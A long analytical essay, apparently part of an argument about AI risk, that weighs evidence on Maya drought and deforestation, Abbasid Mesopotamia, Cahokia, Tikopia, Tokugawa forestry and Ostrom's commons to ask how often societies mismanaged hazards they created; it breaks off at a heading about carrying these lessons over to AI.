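Kennett and colleagues reconstructed past rainfall from a stalagmite in Yok Balum cave, Belize. Water dripping through the cave roof leaves thin layers of calcite, which preserve the mix of light and heavy oxygen in the rain. In this region, rain contains less heavy oxygen in wetter periods, so a larger share of heavy oxygen in a layer indicates a dry spell. Uranium in the stone decays into thorium at a known rate, which allows researchers to date the layers. The team obtained 40 such dates and more than 4,200 oxygen measurements, or about one measurement for every half-year over two thousand years.

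Rain was unusually plentiful from about 440 to 660, when many kingdoms grew. The climate then dried, with a long drought from 820 to 870 and another from 1020 to 1100, the driest period in the record. Kennett and colleagues propose that the collapse had two stages. In the first, the drying after 660 cut harvests, which led to more wars and broke up the larger kingdoms. In the second, the population declined, with its sharpest losses in the eleventh century.

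The dates fit this proposal only loosely. Monument building fell between 800 and 825, mostly before the drought of 820 to 870, although a shorter dry interval had occurred before 800. War records rose in the dry years from 640 to 660 but peaked in the wetter decades that followed, which the team attributed to a lag. An explanation that allows lags of several decades is hard to refute when wet and dry spells keep alternating.

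Evans, Bauska and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of drought during the collapse of the classic Maya civilization*, estimated that annual rainfall during the drought was 41 to 54 per cent lower than today, and up to 70 per cent lower at the driest times. They based this on gypsum from the bed of Lake Chichancanab in the Yucatán Peninsula. Gypsum forms when the lake shrinks, and it traps lake water in its crystals. Light water molecules evaporate more easily than heavy ones, so the trapped water is heavier when the drought is worse.

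Other estimates are smaller. State of the Planet's *Forest Razing by Ancient Maya Worsened Droughts, Says Study* reports a calculation by Martín Medina-Elizalde and Eelco Rohling that the fall may have been as little as 25 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the use of gypsum, which forms only when the lake is low and so gives little evidence about the wetter years in between.

For farmers, the number of dry years in a row matters as much as average rainfall. In *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) took around twelve samples from each yearly layer of a stalagmite, enough to tell the wet season from the dry. They found eight droughts between 871 and 1021 in which the summer rains failed for at least three years running. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, whereas the longest in Yucatán's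 written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten. They also cite estimates that famines after droughts in the colonial period killed 20 to 50 per cent of the Maya population.

The northern capitals of Uxmal and Chichén Itzá fared differently. The kings of Uxmal erected their last dated monument in 907, amid a run of shorter droughts, and their political system probably ended around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. Chichén Itzá weakened during the same droughts but recovered and flourished into the late 900s. The tribute it collected from a wide area may have helped it through bad harvests nearby, and it may have traded maize for more durable goods from central Mexico. It finally declined in the eleventh-century drought.

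The dates in this record could be wrong by six years either way, which is longer than some of the droughts, so it can't show whether a given drought came before or after a king's last monument. The record also comes from the north and starts in 871, after most of the southern dynasties had fallen. It is good evidence that drought could bring down a Maya city, but it is of little help in explaining why the southern cities collapsed.

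### Collapses without a drought

The earliest abandonments were along the Pasión and Usumacinta rivers, which Dunning and colleagues rank among the best-watered parts of the lowlands. This counts against drought as the main cause, because the driest places should then have failed first. Northern capitals also rose as southern ones fell, although northwest Yucatán gets only 300 to 600 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,200 to 1,600 in the south-east of the peninsula. Dunning and colleagues suggest that poor soils and a reliance on rain-fed fields may have left farmers along the two rivers exposed even to a mild drought.

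Demarest, who spent decades excavating along the Pasión River, blames war. The river was the main route for jade and quetzal feathers, which kings needed for their rituals, and rival alliances fought to control it. People began leaving some villages between 700 and 730. Enemies then destroyed several of the main centres, and by 800 many of the city-states had few people or none. Further east, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Lake mud reveals the fate of an ancient Maya city*, a massive fire struck the city of Witzna around 700 and most of its people disappeared. That was more than a century before the drought of 820 to 870.

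Itzan, a Maya centre in the same south-western region, provides a more direct test. In *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied mud from the lake beside it. They compared a chemical trace of human faeces, which rises and falls with the population, with the heavy hydrogen in leaf wax, the same indicator of rainfall that other researchers used on Easter Island and in Greenland. The faecal trace dropped abruptly between about 810 and 950, but the wax showed no drought. Over the whole record, the hydrogen values varied by only 22 parts per thousand, compared with 55 at Lake Salpetén, 95 kilometres away. An earlier study of the lake's mud, reported in CTV News' *How climate change affected the population of this Maya settlement*, had attributed the decline to drought.

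The samples from Itzan are 50 to 100 years apart, so even a 13-year drought could have left little trace. A dry period lasting most of a century would have been harder to miss. Gwinneth and colleagues think Itzan suffered from upheaval elsewhere in the lowlands, which spread through wars and broken trade routes. Drought in other kingdoms may have contributed to that upheaval, in which case it could have harmed Itzan even if the rain there never failed.

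Some evidence even suggests that droughts held cities together. Pittwire's *What really led to the decline of Maya kingdoms?* (2025) describes a study that combined royal inscriptions, climate records and thousands of radiocarbon dates. According to the study, people gathered in cities during earlier droughts because the reservoirs were there. When the rains returned, they could farm on their own again, and many moved back to the countryside. This sequence is plausible but not established, because the study used radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of population, the method that produced conflicting results on Easter Island.

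Irregular rains could also have done harm without a long drought. Braun, Breitenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies*, found that the timing of the rains at Yok Balum became much less regular between 700 and 800. A maize farmer who plants too early or too late can lose the crop even in a year of normal rainfall. The change in timing fits the dates of the first southern collapses better than the drought of 820 to 870 does, but like any climate explanation, it has to account for the cities that survived the same weather.

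### Whether clearing the forest reduced the rain

The Maya may have caused part of the drought themselves by replacing forest with maize fields. A dark forest canopy absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on it, and much of that energy evaporates water, which rises and forms clouds. Maize fields are paler and reflect more sunlight, so less water evaporates and less rain falls.

Cook, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-Columbian deforestation as an amplifier of drought in Mesoamerica*, estimated the size of this effect with a climate model. They compared a run using the fields and forests they believed had existed before Columbus with one using natural forest. In the model, clearing reduced annual rainfall by 5 to 15 per cent, and by 10 to 20 per cent in August and September, late in the growing season. They concluded that deforestation could account for up to 60 per cent of the average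 drying at the time of the collapse.

The 60 per cent figure depends on the total amount of drying. Fifteen is 60 per cent of 25, so the figure fits a total fall in rainfall of about a quarter, the low estimate of Medina-Elizalde and Rohling. If Evans and colleagues are right and rainfall fell by 41 to 54 per cent, a 15 per cent reduction from clearing would account for only about 28 to 37 per cent of the fall. The comparison is rough because one team measured the fall from a fully forested landscape and the other from today's climate.

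Deforestation is also too gradual to explain why a drought began in one year and ended in another. It would have lowered average rainfall, so each natural drought started from a drier baseline and did more damage. The effect probably varied by location. Gwinneth and colleagues suggest it was weaker around Itzan, where mountains force moist air upwards and produce rain regardless of the vegetation below.

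The model result depends on how much forest the Maya had cleared. According to State of the Planet, Cook's team estimated this partly from population records, on the reasonable assumption that more people meant less forest. That assumption seems to fail at Copán. The older evidence of severe clearing there came from the mud of a nearby pond. In *Evidence disputing deforestation as the cause for the collapse of the ancient Maya polity of Copan*, McNeil, Burney and Burney (2010) argued that this mud dated from after the collapse, and they took a longer core from the same pond. It showed forest cover increasing from AD 400 to 900. By about 780 to 980, trees produced 60 to 71 per cent of the pollen. The worst clearing had happened more than sixteen centuries before the kings fell, around 900 BC, when non-woody plants produced almost 90 per cent of the pollen.

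This badly damages Diamond's account of Copán, one of his main Maya examples, but it doesn't refute deforestation everywhere. Copán lies in a mountain valley on the edge of the Maya world, and wind can carry pine pollen a long way, so the share of tree pollen doesn't directly measure how much land was under trees. Dunning and colleagues report that elsewhere in the lowlands forest generally shrank as the population grew. But *Forest change in the northern Yucatan lowlands* found relatively stable forest around Lake Chichancanab, where Evans and colleagues measured the drought. Rain at the lake depends on a much wider area, so this doesn't prove that the drought was natural, but it makes it less likely that local deforestation contributed much to it.

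The Maya harmed themselves in ways unrelated to rainfall, and some of the evidence for this is better. Dunning and colleagues report that the soil in the Puuc hills around Uxmal could have given its best yields for only about 75 years before its fertility declined. Most Puuc towns peaked between about 770 and 870 and then shrank, which is close to what exhausted soil would produce. At Tikal, one of the largest southern cities, *Molecular genetic and geochemical assays reveal severe contamination of drinking water reservoirs* reports mercury and toxin-producing bacteria in two of the main reservoirs. The city had no river, and its people needed the reservoir water most when the rains failed.

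### Kings, trade and the decision to leave

Demarest argues that politics was the deeper cause of the damage the Maya did to their land. They had farmed the lowlands for more than two thousand years and knew how easily the soil and forest could fail, so ignorance is a poor explanation. On this view, kings became powerful by competing through buildings, ceremonies and war, and the same competition eventually destroyed them. Because kings had several wives and many heirs, the number of royal courts kept growing, and each needed food and labour from farmers. Rulers facing rivals wanted more people and bigger harvests immediately, and paid less attention to what the land could support in fifty years.

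Brandeis University's *How Did Ancient Maya Civilization End?* describes Golden and Scherer's related argument that as kingdoms expanded, kings had to govern through lesser lords, who had their own ambitions or were less competent.

*Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands* (Turner and Sabloff, 2012) combines the environmental and political explanations. In their account, centuries of clearing and building had strained the central lowlands, and a drier climate added to the strain. Over the same period, merchants began shipping goods around the peninsula by sea instead of carrying them across it, so the inland rulers lost much of their income. They could no longer afford to maintain the reservoirs and fields that made dense settlement possible. Conflict grew, the rulers lost control, and people decided to move elsewhere in the peninsula rather than maintain the old system.

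This account explains why so few people came back, which drought alone does not. The rains returned and the forest recovered, but trade still went by sea, and anyone resettling the interior would have had to rebuild the reservoirs first. The account is harder to test than a claim about rainfall, because it has so many causes that it can fit almost any sequence of events.

Patricia McAnany and Tomás Gallareta Negrón criticised Diamond more directly in *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection that archaeologists and historians wrote largely in response to him. They argued that such accounts project modern worries about the environment onto the eighth century, and stressed that the Maya people had survived. They put more weight on the weakness of divine kingship, which they called "a double-edge sword" in a passage quoted by Dunning and colleagues, because a ruler with divine privileges was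 also expected to provide for his people. A few lost battles or one dry season could discredit him.

Their criticism weakens the popular story in which the Maya ruined their land and perished. It weakens premise 2 less, because that premise requires only that a society collapsed through a hazard of its own making, and a political system that one bad season could discredit might qualify. They also question how bad the outcome was. The famines and burned towns were harmful, but some of what archaeologists record as collapse may have left people better off, such as farmers who walked away from a failing king and his taxes and wars.

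### When a society causes only part of its collapse

If the Maya were responsible for some of the drought and some of the other damage, anyone counting the case has to decide whether the collapse was self-created. One possible rule is to count it as self-created only if the society would have survived without its own contribution. Another is to give each cause a share and count the case as a fraction of a self-created collapse.

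Suppose, for illustration, that a kingdom collapses whenever rainfall drops by more than 35 per cent. The falls in the table are in percentage points of normal rainfall.

| Natural fall | Further fall from clearing | Would it have collapsed anyway? | Self-created share of the drying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | No, so the collapse is self-created | 25% |
| 40 | 10 | Yes, so it is not | 20% |
| 34 | 2 | No, so it is self-created | 6% |

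The threshold rule suits premise 2 because it depends on whether better management would have saved the kingdom. But it counts the third kingdom as a complete case of self-destruction, even though its people barely affected the rain. It also makes nature fully responsible for all three collapses, since every kingdom would have survived without the natural drought. And if an enemy burns a capital in the same year that famine would have emptied it, the rule implies that neither the war nor the famine caused the collapse, because removing either one would not have prevented it.

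Applying the rule to the real Maya also requires knowing where the threshold was. According to Arizona State University's *Multiple factors, including climate change, led to ancient Maya collapse*, Turner and Sabloff point out that the Maya had withstood at least two earlier long dry periods. It isn't clear whether those droughts were as bad as the ninth-century one. If they were, something else must explain the different outcome, perhaps a larger population or poorer soil. The earlier droughts also weren't harmless. El Mirador, a huge early city in northern Guatemala, was deserted by about 150, in another period of frequent drought.

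Imagining the Maya without their own contribution is also a problem because if they had cleared no forest, they would have had no maize fields, and without maize their kingdoms would not have existed. The comparison has to be with something they could realistically have done, such as keeping more managed woodland, and the answer depends on which alternative one chooses.

The share rule avoids the sudden jumps in the table, but it assumes that causes add up. Suppose drought alone would cut a harvest by 20 per cent and exhausted soil alone by 10 per cent, but together they cut it by 60 per cent because thin soil holds little water. Ending only the drought would recover 50 points, and restoring only the soil would recover 40. These add up to 90 points, more than the 60 that were lost. Averaging over the two orders in which the causes might have arrived assigns 35 points to drought and 25 to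 soil, but averaging is a convention, and nobody has figures like these for the Maya.

Clearing's share of the drying is also different from its share of the collapse. If clearing caused 60 per cent of the drying, and drying was half the reason for the collapse, clearing would account for 30 per cent of the collapse through drying. But the "half" is invented, because war and rainfall have no common unit for comparing their effects. The share rule also attributes part of a collapse to a society's own actions even when it would have collapsed whatever it did.

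It would be more useful to keep the question in the threshold rule but answer it with the probability that the society would have survived if it had managed the hazard. A later calculation can use that probability in setting a case weight. The probability differs across the lowlands. At Copán, better care of the forest would probably have changed little, because the forest was already recovering. In the Puuc hills, farmers who had conserved their soil might still have failed in a 13-year drought.

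The kingdoms along the Pasión would probably have lasted longer if they had fought less. Here too, whether the collapse was self-created depends on whether we consider the kingdoms together or one at a time. Together they created the wars that destroyed them, but any one king faced a danger from outside that he couldn't have ended by disarming.

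## How often past societies managed the hazards they created

Contrary to Premise 3, the known collapses are not a fair sample of how societies have fared with hazards of their own making, and nobody has yet drawn one. Researchers have compiled large collections of past crises, but these count states, deaths or falls in population, not self-created hazards and their outcomes. The wider record is still useful. Medieval Iraq is a better example than Easter Island of a society ruining itself, and there is good evidence that some communities looked after a shared resource for centuries.

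### How fame picks the cases

In a passage reproduced in RealKM's *Collapse*, Diamond describes the cases he chose as some of the "clearest, most familiar, most striking" collapses of the past. Public taste narrows the list further. According to *The human experience of social transformation*, few subjects in archaeology interest the public as much as the end of civilisations.

Societies that built large monuments, such as the statues of Easter Island and the pyramids of Tikal, are also better known than those that quietly succeeded. But small failures are overlooked too, because a hamlet whose people exhausted the soil and moved away may have left nothing that anyone would think to excavate.

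A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let p be the true share of societies that failed, and suppose researchers are k times as likely to study a failure as a success. The share of failures among the studied cases is then

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If 5 per cent of societies failed and failures were ten times as likely as successes to be studied, 34 per cent of the studied cases would be failures. If failures were fifty times as likely to be studied, the share would be 72 per cent. Nobody knows the actual ratio, so we can't work out the true failure rate from the studied cases.

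### What the general reviews found

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who wrote a standard book on collapse in 1988, surveyed the evidence for "overshoot" in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* (2006), written for the *Annual Review of Anthropology*. Overshoot occurs when a population or its consumption outgrows its resources and degrades them. Tainter expected to find more literature than he could cover and was surprised by how few cases anyone had proposed.

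Tainter reviewed claims that past societies collapsed because of overpopulation or mass consumption, and found most of them unsupported. Roman mints burned tons of charcoal until the end of the empire, and forests were growing back in its late period, which counts against some historians' view that deforestation caused Rome's fall. In southern Greece, the periods of erosion don't match the date of the Mycenaean collapse. He found the evidence from Easter Island contradictory. The Maya and the people of Chaco Canyon, a centre of Pueblo culture in New Mexico, had exceeded what their land could support only under rare, extreme conditions. He concluded that there was no confirmed case of a collapse caused by overpopulation or mass consumption. Tainter described himself as conservation-minded and knew how opponents of conservation might use his conclusion.

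His conclusion is only about societies with too many people or too much consumption, whereas premise 2 covers any hazard that a society creates. He blamed his two best candidates for overshoot, both in Mesopotamia, on mismanagement by rulers, so they could still count as self-created cases even though they aren't Malthusian.

In *Collapse, environment, and society*, the geographer Karl Butzer (2012) compared five Old World breakdowns: Egypt's Old Kingdom, its New Kingdom, Islamic Mesopotamia, the Fayum oasis in Egypt and Axum in Ethiopia. Institutional failures, such as incompetence, corruption or a disputed succession, came early in every case except possibly Axum. He found documented environmental degradation, such as soil erosion, only at Axum. Droughts and poor floods helped start several of the others, and civil war or invasion mattered as much as climate.

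The Old Kingdom shows what he meant by institutional failure. Pharaohs exempted temple estates from tax and later extended the exemption to powerful courtiers. Eventually much of the best land was untaxed, while the treasury kept paying for mortuary cults. Egypt then lost its trade through the port of Byblos, and the Nile floods may have failed. After Pepi II died in about 2184 BC, some twenty powerless kings ruled in succession over about two decades, and the country broke up.

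A shrinking tax base is a self-created hazard under the definition used here, which exposes a difficulty with premise 1. If bad government counts as a hazard, nearly every collapse is partly self-created. But nearly every society has had some bad government, and most of them were getting by in any given year. If only damage to natural resources counts, there are fewer failures and fewer successes. A critic who counts corruption when listing failures but only deforestation when listing successes will get a high failure rate regardless of what actually happened.

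Butzer also looked at societies that had survived. The other cases in the same special issue of the journal gave him two more collapses, Greenland and the Maya, and four societies that changed fundamentally without breaking down: the prehistoric Levant, Iceland, Cyprus and colonial Mexico. That makes seven collapses in eleven cases, or 64 per cent. Butzer didn't calculate this rate, and he was right not to, because the special issue was about collapse and many of the hazards came from outside the societies.

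Both reviews support a warning from Haldon et al. (2018) that catastrophist accounts of the past tend to understate how complicated the causes were, and so encourage simple answers to present problems.

### The best defence of the older view

The book *Questioning Collapse* was the most direct challenge to Diamond's cases, and he reviewed it in *Nature*. A 2010 post of the same title on the anthropology blog Savage Minds quotes his main reply. He saw no sense in calling a society "heart-warmingly resilient" if most of its people vanished, or if it lost writing and state government for centuries. He wrote that such a severe decline needed explaining even if many people survived it.

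McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues replied in *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse* (2010). They complained that Jared Diamond had not told readers of his review that the book criticised his own work, and repeated that many people had survived these episodes and some had flourished. A writer at the blog Savage Minds found the critics more persuasive but thought the two sides mostly disagreed about interpretation.

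Diamond is more persuasive on what counts as collapse, since the survival of the Maya people doesn't show that their kingdoms survived. His critics are more persuasive on some of the facts. McAnany and colleagues report that Niels Lynnerup, who studied the Norse skeletons, had no idea what evidence Diamond was referring to when Diamond said the Greenlanders starved. They also say that Chaco Canyon never had a great forest for its people to cut down. But they add that builders brought in timber from increasingly distant forests as nearer ones ran out, which concedes part of Diamond's point.

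Diamond can also fairly say that he studied successes as well as failures. American Scientist describes his method as comparing societies that did and did not collapse, and *Collapse* has a chapter on successes. His weakest reply concerns Easter Island. In a passage quoted in RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory*, he wrote that nearly every other archaeologist working there considered Hunt and Lipo "transparently wrong". Later work on genomes and radiocarbon dates has mostly supported Hunt and Lipo on whether the population crashed.

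The best argument for the older view is that Tainter's standard was too strict. He set the Maya and Chaco aside because they might have survived if not for an extreme drought. But droughts recur, and a society that uses up its spare land and water in good years makes the next drought more dangerous. On this view, several collapses that look like natural disasters were partly self-created.

This is a good argument, but it adds successes to the count as well as failures. Many other societies must have used up their reserves and then had decent weather, or suffered a drought and barely survived. Each of them faced the same hazard and managed it, though perhaps only by luck.

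### Salt and taxes in Mesopotamia

Other candidates for failure have to meet the conditions in premise 2, just as the famous three do.

Southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, is the standard example of farmers poisoning their own soil. River water contains a little dissolved salt. When farmers irrigate heavily and drain their fields poorly, the water table rises, water evaporates from the surface and the salt stays behind. In 1958 Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams proposed that this had undermined the Third Dynasty of Ur, which expanded the region's canals and ruled from about 2100 to 2000 BC.

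In Tainter's summary, average yields fell from 2,030 litres of grain per hectare before about 2300 BC to 1,134 under the dynasty and 718 by 1700 BC. Farmers under the dynasty also sowed 55.1 litres of seed per hectare, twice as much as before. By these figures, earlier farmers harvested about 74 litres for each litre they sowed, compared with about 21 under the dynasty. A return of 74 to 1 seems suspiciously high for ancient grain farming. If the early figure is too high, the decline was less steep than it looks.

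The Assyriologist Marvin Powell disputed the whole theory in 1985, arguing that its supporters had misread the texts and that Sumerian farmers knew how to wash salt out of a field. War in Iraq later kept archaeologists from collecting evidence that might settle the question. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because the dynasty fell when invaders from Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, sacked Ur, and the lowest yields came about three centuries later. Salt may well have weakened the state, but the case is too uncertain to count as a clear failure.

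The collapse of Mesopotamia under the Abbasid caliphs, who came to power in 750, is much better documented. They paid for enormous building projects and frequent wars with Byzantium by taxing farmers more heavily. According to Tainter, the tax stayed the same whatever the yield. Officials stopped waiving it when crops failed and sometimes demanded it before the harvest, so farmers had to work their land intensively, and salt built up in the soil again. The canals had also grown too large for villages to maintain without help from the government, which was becoming unstable.

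Between 788 and 915 the state's revenue fell by 55 per cent, and in many districts it fell by 90 per cent within a lifetime. By the eleventh century the occupied area in parts of Mesopotamia had shrunk by 94 per cent, and town life disappeared for centuries across some 10,000 square kilometres. The rulers demanded more as harvests fell, and Tainter thinks news of the failing farms either never reached them or made no difference to them.

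Butzer tells a similar story with more emphasis on politics. He blames wasteful spending, rapacious tax collectors, rebellions, and the Seljuk invaders who destroyed the province of Khuzistan in about 1015. The irrigation system had already failed when the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, so they can't have caused it. He thinks the desert returned mainly because people stopped maintaining the canals, rather than because the land was permanently damaged. He also thinks the decline took as long as 300 years, which is slow for a collapse, although revenue fell much faster.

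This is probably the best example of a large, literate state causing its own collapse, and it meets the factual test more clearly than any of the three famous cases. Outsiders contributed, but the rulers imposed the taxes and created the dependence on central maintenance. It may be less well known because it doesn't fit a simple story about people greedily cutting down their forests.

### Floods that left no mud

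Cahokia, near present-day St Louis, was the largest town north of Mexico around 1100, with more than 10,000 people by many estimates. By 1400 it was empty. In 1993 Neal Lopinot and William Woods proposed that its people had stripped the nearby bluffs of trees, so rain ran off the bare slopes and flooded the fields and houses below.

Tainter doubted this because people who had built huge earthen mounds and moved whole settlements could surely have moved a short distance uphill. Caitlin Rankin and two colleagues tested the idea in a 2021 paper. Repeated floods of that kind should have left layers of sediment, so they dug beside a mound on low ground near a creek, where the layers would be easy to find. They found instead that the ground surface had stayed stable from the town's occupation until the nineteenth century.

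The excavation covered one part of a large site, so it can't show that Cahokia never ran short of wood. Samuel Muñoz and others had found mud in nearby lakes from a major Mississippi flood in about 1200. But a flood that large depends on rain across the Mississippi basin, not on how many trees one town cut down. Cahokia lost its people and its political order, but nobody has shown that a self-created hazard was the reason, so it shouldn't be counted as a failure to manage one.

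### Two hazards that societies managed

Tikopia is an island of about five square kilometres in the south-west Pacific, much smaller than Easter Island. Archaeologists Patrick Kirch and Douglas Yen found that its first settlers, who arrived nearly 3,000 years ago, burned forest for gardens and depleted the wild birds and shellfish they ate. Over many centuries their descendants replaced the forest with layers of nut and fruit trees, with yams and other crops growing beneath them. Diamond writes that in about 1600 they killed all their pigs, which were destroying gardens and eating food that people needed.

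When the anthropologist Raymond Firth lived on Tikopia in the late 1920s, its roughly 1,200 people still depended mainly on what the island produced. Their methods of limiting the population included abortion, infanticide and discouraging younger sons from marrying. Some young men put to sea with little hope of reaching land. Tikopia counts as a case of a managed hazard because its people adapted, sometimes brutally, and kept their chiefs and clans.

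Tokugawa Japan brought its own deforestation under control on a large scale. After the civil wars ended in about 1600, lords built castles and cities so fast that they stripped much of the country's accessible forest. In 1657 a fire destroyed most of Edo, now Tokyo, and rebuilding it took still more timber. As the historian Conrad Totman has described, the government warned in 1666 that felling was causing erosion and floods, and it ordered people to plant seedlings. Officials and villages limited who could cut which trees, and planting became common in the following century. The population levelled off at about 30 million, and the forests recovered.

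Japan's success also depended on luck. Japan has heavy rain and young volcanic soil, so trees grow back quickly, and it had few sheep or goats to eat the seedlings. It also moved some of the pressure elsewhere by taking fish and fertiliser from Hokkaido, at the expense of the Ainu who lived there. Savage Minds raises the same problem with Dutch farming, which can look sustainable if one ignores the land in Brazil that grows its animal feed. But moving a hazard is a common way of managing one, so excluding every such case would leave few successes.

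Like the failures, these successes are not a random sample. Diamond included both successes in *Collapse* as hopeful contrasts, and writers on the subject have kept returning to them since.

### Rules for shared pastures

The best field evidence of successful management comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Hardin had used a hypothetical pasture to argue that herders who share land will ruin it unless a government or a private owner takes control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined real pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, and found that some communities had shared them successfully for centuries without either.

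In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check compliance, and the rule tied each family's share of the grass to the hay it grew on its own land. Ostrom also drew on Margaret McKean's research in Japan, where thousands of villages held about 12 million hectares in common under the Tokugawa. She had found no commons that suffered ecological ruin while its village still ran it as one.

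Ostrom identified conditions that the long-lived arrangements had in common:

- It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries lay.
- The rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them.
- The people who watched for cheating were users themselves or answered to them.
- A first offence brought a small penalty, and repeated offences brought larger ones.
- Users could settle disputes cheaply and nearby.
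- The government accepted their right to organise.

Larger systems also needed several levels of organisation, with small groups inside bigger ones. Some Turkish fisheries, with many newcomers and no agreed rules, lacked most of these conditions, and their users were still competing for a shrinking catch. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found fairly good support for the conditions.

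Ostrom's work refutes the claim that people who share a resource inevitably destroy it, but it can't show how often they manage it successfully. She included long-lived institutions because they had lasted, which rules out a village that ruined its pasture and dispersed. Her evidence is therefore biased toward success, the opposite of Diamond's bias. She also studied only communities of about 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on a renewable resource. They could usually see the damage and had time to correct a bad rule.

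### What the large datasets count

Using a large dataset ought to avoid hand-picking cases, and several now exist. Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and others analysed the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Philip Riris and colleagues compared recoveries from population decline around the world. *Navigating polycrisis* (2023) draws on a database of past crises. Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys the rise and fall of states over about 5,000 years. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted events that killed a large share of humanity in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*.

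| Source | Unit counted | Outcome recorded | Are self-created hazards separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffer, Kemp and others | Premodern states | When the state ended | No |
| Riris and colleagues | 154 population downturns in 16 regions | Depth of the fall and speed of recovery | No |
| *Navigating polycrisis* | 169 crises | How many of 13 kinds of harm occurred | No |
| Kemp's book | States and empires | How they rose and fell | Partly |
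| Steinhardt | Events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity | Deaths | No |

Scheffer, Kemp and others used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. This fits the idea that states gradually undermine themselves, for example by damaging their land or letting inequality grow. But the data don't distinguish states that fell apart from those conquered by a stronger neighbour.

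Every premodern state eventually ends, so the share that failed means little unless it covers a stated period. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* cites a median lifespan of about 200 years for premodern societies. If the risk were constant, a state would have a 29 per cent chance of ending in any century, which is a usable base rate for the end of a state from any cause. The rate for self-created hazards must be lower, but the data don't show by how much.

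Riris and colleagues come closer to counting successes, because they recorded recoveries as well as declines. They found that populations with frequent downturns became better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups but were also more resilient overall. Selection may explain part of the pattern, since only populations that survived their early downturns could have later ones. The study also relied on large sets of radiocarbon dates, which have the same problems that made Easter Island's record hard to interpret, and it measured population size rather than the survival of institutions.

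The crises in *Navigating polycrisis* range from assassinations of rulers to civil war and collapse, and a few led to none of the 13 harms. Many environmental shocks did not lead to a crisis, and many crises had no major environmental cause, which is evidence against blaming every crisis on drought or deforestation. But the database includes only crises, so it leaves out any society that dealt with a hazard before it became a crisis.

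In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues examined eight centuries of yearly building and climate records from the American Southwest. They found signs of growing fragility before four of five major social transformations. Because the study covers only five events in one region, it can't show how often societies in general avoid such transformations.

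Kemp comes closest to separating self-created causes from other causes. He calls states and empires built on domination "Goliaths", and argues that their elites took more and more from everyone else, leaving the society too weak to withstand a war, drought or epidemic. He also argues that many ordinary people lived better after such a state fell. In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer (2025) describes Kemp's book as a warning that global society is nearing collapse. In *Remember David*, Smaje (2026) praises its clear framework and historical depth, though he already expects collapse.

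If Kemp is right, most of these states created the hazard that ended them. But almost all of them were unequal and almost all ended, so inequality alone can't distinguish the states that fell early from those that lasted. One would need to know whether more equal states survived longer under similar pressures. Kemp also co-authored the study of ageing states, so the two works don't independently support each other.

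Steinhardt avoided picking memorable stories by setting a threshold first. He kept every event in Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters that killed at least 0.1 per cent of the people then alive. That left 85 events, 51 of them since 1500. Eleven of those 51 killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, or about two a century. Events that killed 10 per cent were about a tenth as common. He suspected that the apparent surge in events between 1850 and 1950 came from better records.

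People clearly created some of these disasters. Wars and forced labour account for 39 of the 85, and bad policy caused or worsened many of the 28 famines. But Steinhardt's rate measures disasters per year, while premise 3 depends on the share of hazards that ended badly. Two disasters a century could mean that people mishandled two of three hazards, or two of three hundred.

His threshold also picks out very different events. In 1700 the world had about 600 million people, so an event had to kill about 600,000 to qualify, roughly 200 times the population of Easter Island. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which government policy largely caused, easily qualifies. It killed tens of millions of people, but the government stayed in power, so the definition used here uncomfortably counts one of the worst man-made disasters in history as a hazard that China managed.

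### Whether any frequency is defensible

The failure rate depends on what is counted as a single case. Among the clearer cases, Abbasid Mesopotamia and the southern Maya count as failures, and Tikopia, Tokugawa Japan and Iceland as successes, so the failure rate is two in five, or 40 per cent. If each of the 39 Maya centres that Kennett and colleagues counted is treated as a separate failure, the rate rises to 40 in 43, or 93 per cent. If the Maya are one case again but each of a few thousand Japanese village commons counts as a success, it falls below 0.1 per cent.

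There is currently no defensible estimate of how often past societies managed the hazards they created, and premise 3 fails as it stands. The true rate may still be high. Societies do seem to have damaged their resources far more often than they have collapsed as a result. Tainter notes that people wiped out large animals in many places, apparently without causing a single collapse, and Icelandic society survived severe soil erosion. No one knows whether collapse followed in one case in ten or one in a thousand, and cases involving hazards that come from bad government are even harder to count.

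A researcher could do better by choosing the places before looking at what happened to them. Diamond and Rolett came close to this when they compared dozens of Pacific islands, but they measured forest loss rather than whether each society survived. Someone could take the same islands, or every large irrigated valley in the ancient world, and record how badly people in each place damaged the resource and whether their institutions lasted. Until then, anyone who uses a failure rate in a forecast should try several very different rates and see whether the forecast changes.

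## Whether pre-industrial failures carry over to AI

Premise 4 requires only that the causes of past failures can also operate with AI, which is one of the four tests for including a case in the reference class. The societies' specific circumstances, such as thin soil or dependence on a spring seal hunt, don't have to recur. Several of the causes can operate with AI, particularly the temptation to take a profitable risk that rivals would probably take anyway. AI also differs from the past cases in important ways, most of which make it harder to manage than a shrinking forest.

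### Diamond's four ways of failing

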